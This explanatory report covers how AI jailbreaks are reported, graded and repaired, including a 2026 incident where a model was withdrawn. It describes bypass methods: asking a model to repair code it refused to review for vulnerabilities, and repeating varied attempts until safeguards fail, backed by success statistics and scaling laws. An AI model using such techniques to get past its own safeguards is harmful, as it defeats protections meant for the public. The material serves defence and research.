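Google keeps jailbreaks out of its reward programme partly because their impact and duplicates are hard to judge, and partly because it believes fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company still encourages people to report them through other routes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both views can be right, since blocking a known technique is much easier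 than removing the weakness behind it. But if repairs do take a long time, that is a reason to find out about jailbreaks early.

### One report for several companies

Reporting a shared flaw involves a lot of paperwork. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53.

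Long report forms put people off, but shortening them can omit details that engineers need. A report that identifies the model only as "Claude" leaves out the version, the mode, and whether the reporter used it on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has six required fields and shows optional ones only when earlier answers make them relevant. It then produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. The teacher's report might go to the reading assistant's owner, the model's developer and the CERT Coordination Center. The center's staff would review it and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with everyone affected, as Carnegie Mellon University explains. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard identifier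 for a publicly known software flaw.

The system went online on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. At that stage it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It can save a researcher a day of filling in forms, but it can't make a developer act on a report. Someone bound by a bounty's confidentiality terms would still need consent to use it.

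Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to repair the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would then pay a reward and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

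CERT already does similar work for software, so the idea is plausible. But participating developers would pay for the rewards, so the clearing house would need some protection against a funder that disliked its grades.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a common standard for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations its strongest models for defensive work. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

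| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
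| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the grader stops there and assigns level 0.

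Graders may raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A public, easy and broad technique that barely helps an attacker scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult and narrow one that gives expert-level help scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, even if its one result is an unknown security hole in software that half the world's banks use. Anthropic gives a very similar case as a reason to raise the level. Other reasons are that no repair will be available soon, or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

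#### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used Java logging component. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given an attacker a great deal. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so a jailbreak that produces the same output now has zero capability gain, and the level drops to 0.

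The reading assistant's owner might reason in the same way. Revealing a novel's ending does damage on the day the book comes out, but much less a year later, when fan sites have already published it.

SecurityBrief UK notes that a technique can also qualify as a gain if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, even if the attacker could already achieve the same result. This is sensible, because enough skilled people with enough time could in principle do nearly everything a model does in cybersecurity.

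#### Who chooses the baseline

One objection is that the developer chooses the baseline its model is compared with. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so a developer could dismiss any finding by choosing a strong enough baseline. The ban on lowering the final level doesn't prevent this.

If a company names the models it compared, anyone who has the jailbreak report can check that choice by running the same test on them. Outsiders can't easily do this when the report is confidential. The result also depends on how the test is set up. A weaker model may find a flaw when given the right file but miss it in a million lines of code, and people making the comparison after the fact can easily give that hint without meaning to.

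The baseline also rises with every release. A developer that releases a capable model with weak safeguards makes later jailbreaks look less serious, including jailbreaks of its own products. Comparing a jailbreak with the baseline is the right way to decide whether to repair one product, since blocking something that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. But it is a poor way to measure whether the industry is becoming more dangerous, because every jailbreak could score zero while attackers' abilities grew each year.

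The objection is therefore a good argument for outside graders and published comparisons, but not for a fixed baseline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues similarly that companies shouldn't own the standard that rates their own models. It suggests handing the work to an established body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

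Resilient Cyber also says the draft CJS scale doesn't account for where a model is used. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS, the system that inspired the scale, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades, but its basic score doesn't account for where the software runs or whether anyone is attacking it. The US government has stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines for that reason.

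Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would reduce the risk that each developer keeps its own, but it doesn't settle who should do the grading, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all members of the Forum.

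### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had told the US government the date several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Testers had found jailbreaks, but no universal one. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

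A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken the model and posted screenshots on explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. A review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

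A jailbreak usually means getting a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's definition is narrower. It is reasonable for deciding whether to take a product offline, but it also lets a company say that nobody has jailbroken its model when many people have got around the model's refusals.

#### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different bypass. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives a first-hand description by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the research. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked for that instead. The researchers then used several manual steps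 to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses, because the model has to locate a vulnerability before repairing it.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

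At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the government's order. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees as well as customers. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use Fable 5.

#### The government's concern

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

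Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release, so a quick bypass is evidence about those safeguards even if its first output is harmless. But the evidence is fairly weak, because getting into the classifiers' wide safety margin is much easier than reaching the dangerous material they are meant to block.

#### Anthropic's account and its critics

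On June 12 Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It objected that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

Its fuller account on June 30 added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This made the bypass somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

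If those tests were fair, the bypass that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market scores zero for capability gain and is level 0 on the CJS scale. It would have scored highly for ease of use and discoverability, since it needed only an ordinary request, but the grader would have stopped at the zero for capability gain. Anthropic drafted the scale after the incident, so this result is a weak test of it. Five of the eight comparison models were also Anthropic's.

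Moussouris agreed with Anthropic about the danger and went further, denying that the technique was a bypass because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She also argued that the controls would not slow attackers, who could use foreign models or ones with openly published weights.

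Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and was one of very few outsiders who had read the research. But Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer, and an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a partisan and that her involvement may have made relations worse. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their claim that other models could do similar work is somewhat credible, but most of them had not seen Amazon's research, so their support is little evidence about its details.

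CNAS complained that the government had no settled way to find out how serious the jailbreak was, and took neither side on that question itself. It proposed a standing process in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and assess the risk. The response would then match the risk, ranging from a patch to limiting access to verified users to shutting off public access.

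For the assessment, CNAS suggested four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content is, and how many people can reproduce it. The fourth, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task. This is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. The process would have included testing the Amazon technique on other models, which could have settled much of the argument before anyone issued an order.

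#### The return

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which the government had treated as inadequate when it issued its order.

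Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also said it would set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. The channel for cyber jailbreaks opened at the same time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why that channel's terms are much more open than those of the biology bounty, and the timing supports their view.

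### How developers repair a jailbreak

Developers usually start by retraining a classifier. Engineers reproduce the reported technique, create many variants of it and add harmless requests that look similar. They train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, then choose how suspicious a request must be before the product blocks it. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can replace it without retraining or rereleasing that model.

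In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well defences work when they are built from very few examples. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they started with as few as one successful attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these to train five kinds of defence for three models, including GPT-4o.

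The best defence was a retrained input classifier. With one example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate on average by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Filters that matched particular patterns of text also did well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effect against altered ones.

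Generating more examples helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google, since a company can often block a known technique quickly. But the 2024 models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was looking for a way round the new defence. The method also assumes that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, from a report or its logs.

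#### The cost of the Fable 5 repair

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but that rate does not apply to jailbreaks in general. When the technique still gets through, Anthropic expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the extra false positives occur during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many there are.

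Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests can affect many people, because attacks are rare. Suppose a coding service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them are attacks that use the technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of those. If it also wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the other requests, it interrupts about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops.

Moussouris regards this as the harm she predicted. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. She was right that blocking the technique would hinder defenders, though too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block it.

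The case for this repair is weaker than the 99% figure makes it look. When the classifier blocks a request, the product passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so defenders and attackers may both lose little. The new classifier makes more sense as a way to keep people further from Fable 5's stronger abilities, and as a step needed to get the model back on the market.

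#### Changing the model itself

A developer can also retrain the main model to refuse the technique. This takes longer, because the developer has to check that the new version still does everything else properly, but it can protect the model even when a classifier misses the attack. OpenAI's success against "Fake Chain-of-Thought" injections came with new models trained partly on such attacks. However, a retrained model may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse.

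| Repair | Main advantage | Main side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Quick, and leaves the main model unchanged | Blocks harmless requests that look similar |
| Filter for a known pattern | Very quick and cheap | Easy to avoid by altering the attack |
| Retrain the model | Can work where a classifier misses the attack | Slow, and can cause refusals elsewhere |
| Restrict or suspend access | Stops the attack at once | Takes the product away from honest users |

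None of these measures can prevent jailbreaks permanently. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. The proof does not establish how much work it takes to find a prompt that succeeds, and a good repair can greatly increase that work.

#### Results since July

Anthropic does not appear to have published results from its cyber jailbreak channel in the five months since it opened. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean weaker safeguards or more people looking. Anthropic could publish much more useful information without describing how any jailbreak works: the severity of each confirmed jailbreak, the time taken to repair it, and the share of old techniques that still worked when retested later.

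## Why repeated attempts succeed

Even a good safeguard leaves some chance that an attack will work, and an attacker who fails can try again. In a brute-force prompt attack, a program sends many variants of a request until one works. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may therefore give little protection against someone who can make thousands of them.

### Refusal as a matter of probability

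The product picks tokens partly at random, so a prompt it usually refuses may succeed if repeated. Suppose a reader asks the reading assistant for a story's ending. After training, the model gives a 99.9% probability to opening words that lead to a refusal and 0.1% to words that lead to the ending. The assistant will then reveal the ending about once in a thousand tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers to each of a set of unchanged requests and used a language model to judge the answers. Half of the requests produced at least one answer judged harmful. The researchers call this "probabilistic suppression", because training has made the harmful answer rare without removing it.

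A developer can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. But an attacker can still reword the request, which changes the token probabilities. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated attacks on text models at temperatures of one and zero. The lower temperature cut the success rate by 27.7 percentage points on one model but by only 0.7 on another.

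### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, the formula gives 63%. The chance is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 attempts contain two or three successes and others contain none. When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pk), which also gave the bounds for unclaimed bounty prizes, with hours in place of attempts.

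If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 0.69 / *p* attempts for an even chance of at least one success. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured *p* for several kinds of attack, and counted a success only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. One-shot attempts at persuasion worked 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. If every request were equally difficult, an even chance would take about 165 attempts on Fable 5, 23 on Opus 4.8 and 9 on Fable 5.1.

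### Requests of different difficulty

Requests vary in difficulty, and this changes the result a great deal. Suppose half the reading assistant's endings have p = 0.01, perhaps because reviewers have already hinted at them, and the other half have p = 0.00001. The last column below shows the formula's prediction if every ending had the average chance, about 0.005.

| Attempts per ending | Easy half | Hard half | Average success | Prediction from one average *p* |
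|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

After a few hundred attempts, the attacker has obtained nearly all the easy endings, so further progress depends on the hard ones. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, average success rises only about four percentage points. As long as attempts are independent, using a single average for all endings can only overstate the attacker's success.

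In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on a small Google model, making 100 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests against each defence. The first defence, which had the model assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on 12 requests. The second, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded on just 10 requests. If all requests had been equally difficult, the attacker would have been expected to succeed on 18 requests against the first defence and 99 against the second. Instead, the classifier repeatedly failed to block the same few requests.

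Some requests are hard to jailbreak on many models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

### The power law

Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 forbidden requests up to 10,000 times. They eventually succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Sonnet, a single plain attempt worked 0.6% of the time, while 100 varied attempts succeeded on 41% of the requests. Both models are now long out of date, but the way success rose with the number of attempts is still important.

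If S(k) is the average success rate after *k* attempts, the results for most of the models roughly followed a power law:

−ln S(k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The negative logarithm on the left is zero when every request has succeeded, and grows as success becomes rarer. The constant *a* sets the level of the curve, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly success rises with more attempts. Making ten times as many attempts divides the negative logarithm by 10^b. Sonnet's rise from 41% to 78% implies an exponent of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided the negative logarithm by 1.9. GPT-4o's rise from 50% to 89% over the same range implies an exponent of about 0.39.

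This improvement is slow even though the chance that every attempt at a single request fails, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by how much requests vary in difficulty. After *k* attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with *p* below about 1/k. If the share of requests with *p* below any small value *x* is proportional to x^b, then the share that have not yet succeeded is proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law. The reading assistant example had two groups of endings. A real set of requests has many groups of increasing difficulty, and an attacker gets through the easier ones first.

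Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the probabilities near zero have this distribution. This also explained an exception in the data. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with every request within the permitted attempts. Because it had no group of extremely hard requests, the attacker's success rate rose faster than a power law.

#### Level and slope

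A defence that divides every request's *p* by ten changes the level of the curve but not its exponent. The attacker gets the old results back by making ten times as many attempts.

A defence lowers the exponent only if it reduces small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. If it squared every *p*, for example, a 1 in 100 chance would become 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 100,000 chance would become 1 in 10 billion, and the exponent would halve. A defence that made some requests impossible to unlock would be better still, because average success would then level off below 100% however many attempts the attacker made.

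Zhang and colleagues suggest using a separate safety check with no randomness. When a model judges a request and answers it in the same piece of text, every new attempt gives the attacker another random safety decision. A separate check with no randomness gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so the attacker has to vary the text to look for a version that passes. They did not measure how much computing the check would need or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

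### Results for recent models

Developers now publish some results by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In a Gray Swan benchmark, "very strong" attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each.

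| Test | First attempt | After more attempts | Prediction from one average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browsing | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, browsing | 2.93% | 92.87% within 64 | 85% |
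| GPT-5.5, browsing | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 | 27% |

The Claude results all fall below the prediction, as expected if some cases are much harder than others. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are above it, which independent attempts with a fixed *p* could not produce. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* revised each injection in response to the agent, so later attempts were better than the first. GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate is based on only five successes, but even the top of its 95% interval would predict only about 52%.

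Sonnet 5 held up far better than GPT-5.5 under persistent attack, but a buyer who looked only at first attempts would have picked GPT-5.5. Both models resisted attacks better when the attacker's goal was to make the agent change something in an application than when it was to get a false answer. Attacks seeking a change had success rates of 7.90% against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5.

Per-attempt success rates also depend on who is attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, about a tenth of the rate in Gray Swan's benchmark. With 12,000 attempts, that was still around 60 successes.

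Safeguards outside the model help, but repeated attempts can still get past them. When Opus 4.6 was using a computer, they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without these safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker who makes many queries can also get past the classifiers that guard several Claude models against biological misuse.

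Newer models have improved considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This very good result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind.

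Buyers can't make this comparison for every product. When VentureBeat compared safety documents for spring 2026 models, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published Gray Swan's 15-attempt estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

A limit on attempts helps most with models that are already fairly robust. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts were enough to jailbreak the small open model Qwen3-8B on every request, so a limit of ten would not have stopped any of the attacks. On OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, most of the attacker's gains came between 10 and 50 attempts.

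### Predicting a large attack from a small test

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so developers would like to estimate the result from a smaller test. They could measure each request's success rate in, say, 100 attempts and put it into the formula. This fails for requests that never succeed in those 100 attempts, which are the ones that matter in a long attack. Their measured rate is zero, so the formula predicts that they will never succeed, however many attempts are made.

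*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better method, called SABER. It assumes that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. SABER fits this curve to the number of successes on each request. The fitted curve usually includes some requests with a very small *p*, so a request with no successes in the test can still succeed later.

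For a large number of attempts *N*, the Beta distribution gives

S(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. Once success is near 100%, this is practically the same as the power law, with α as the exponent. The most accurate version of SABER avoids calculating *C* by starting from the success rate already measured after *n* attempts:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

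If testers obtained 60% of the reading assistant's endings in 100 attempts each, and α were 0.4, SABER would predict 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%, after 1,000 attempts each. With α = 0.2, it would predict about 75%. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a small α therefore means that risk grows slowly, although they say the opposite at one point.

In tests on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In the hardest case, the true rate was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the obvious method predicted 67.0%.

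SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it estimated that unlocking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true number was 484. The tests used only GPT-4.1 mini and that small Llama model, so SABER's accuracy on a leading product with several layers of protection is unknown.

Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that is more successful on the first attempt may not remain so over repeated attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started out less successful than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

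### When growth becomes exponential

A power law requires some requests that are almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, asked what happens when an attack is strong enough to remove them. Their model gives the average failure rate after *k* attempts as

1 − S(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

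The exponent ν plays the same role as *b* and α. The new quantity, μ, depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the last factor disappears, leaving a power law. If even the safest request has a *p* above some positive minimum, μ is positive and the share of requests that survive every attempt eventually falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, fewer than one request in 20,000 would survive 1,000 attempts.

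How the success rate grows with repeated attempts depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, adding optimised text to the prompt moved the small model Llama 3.2 3B towards exponential growth. A stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law under attack.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both descriptions. He attacked small open models with up to 10,000 variants of each request and found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, so extra attempts became increasingly effective. A power law fitted to a short test would then understate the danger of a long attack. SABER's results are consistent with this, since its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations.

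Biroli's own model assumes that each request has a barrier to unsafe answers and that each variant of the request adds a random barrier. After being fitted to 100 variants per request, it typically predicted the share of requests that would still have produced no unsafe answer after a much longer attack to within a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other.

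Biroli attributes the exponential growth in his data to the limited number of test requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the failure rate depends only on that request and falls exponentially. The failure rate in the reading assistant example would also fall exponentially after a few hundred thousand attempts. When Biroli used longer lists, the exponential phase began later, which is good evidence for his explanation. It doesn't rule out Halder and colleagues' mechanism, because a strong attack could still give every request a minimum chance of success. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the strong attack with longer lists and checking whether the exponential phase still begins later.

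In Biroli's model, a language model whose barriers vary widely is weaker against short attacks but stronger against very long ones than a language model with the same average barrier and less variation. A developer could use this by setting the highest barriers for the most dangerous requests and accepting more failures on minor ones.

### What the formulas leave out

The basic formula assumes independent attempts, but an attacker who resends one prompt learns less from each new try. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that, for prompt injections against an open model, ten varied attempts had a 99.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 93.6% for a single prompt sent ten times. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

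Testers can accidentally make their attempts dependent on each other. Zhang and colleagues found that in one early test they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, which amounted to a single attempt. They now recommend checking how many of the answers are different.

Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts per request, 63% of the requests would wrongly count as successful attacks. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked apparent successes by hand. When Biroli had people review a sample of answers, they agreed with only 14% of one automated judge's flags and 79% of another's. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 50% success rate, which rose to 100% when they counted successes by matching keywords.

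Even a real success may be of little use to the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' most successful attack on a defended model, 67 of 100 requests produced a harmful answer, but only 24 produced specific, practical help.

An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose 1,000 requests for a book's ending produce 979 refusals, 20 plausible but invented endings and the real one. The refusals are easy to discard, but someone who hasn't read the book then has 21 endings to choose from. A criminal looking for working malware can run each program to see what it does, so wrong answers are easy to rule out. Repeated attempts help much less with a chemical weapon, where each answer would need laboratory testing. The formulas also leave out the time and accounts an attacker needs to make the attempts.

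## How query limits slow an attacker

A rate limit slows an attacker who relies on repeated attempts. Depending on how high the operator sets the limit and what it counts, 10,000 attempts can take ten minutes or more than three months.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest limit uses a fixed window, which divides time into blocks and resets the request count at the start of each one. *Rate limiting*, a guide from the web traffic company Cloudflare, gives the example of ten requests per ten minutes, counted from 12:00. A user who sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 gets all 20 through, because the count reset at 12:10. A sliding window counts the requests made in the ten minutes before each new one. At 12:11 that count still includes the ten requests from 12:09, so the service rejects the new ones.

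The token bucket gives each user a store of credits that refills at a steady rate. (The "tokens" in the name are these credits, not the word fragments that models process.) Let *C* be the most credits the bucket can hold, *r* the number added per minute, *B* the current balance and Δt the minutes since the last update. When a request arrives, the service first updates the balance:

B ← min(C, B + r × Δt)

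If the balance is at least one credit, the service accepts the request and subtracts one. Otherwise it rejects the request. Suppose the reading assistant's owner chooses C = 10 and r = 1, and a reader starts with a full bucket.

| Time | Credits after refill | Requests sent | Accepted | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 12:03 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 12:05 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
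| 12:20 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Fifteen minutes passed before the last request, but the bucket holds only ten credits, so the other five were lost.

In any *T* minutes, the bucket lets through at most *C* + *rT* requests. That is 20 in ten minutes, the same worst case as Cloudflare's fixed window. Over a week it is 10,090, and the initial ten are a negligible part of that total. The choice of method therefore matters for limiting sudden bursts but makes little difference to an attacker planning 10,000 attempts.

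Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the Claude API uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. Google's Gemini API has a daily request quota that resets at midnight Pacific time and a spending limit that covers a rolling ten minutes. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a rejected request has to wait longer.

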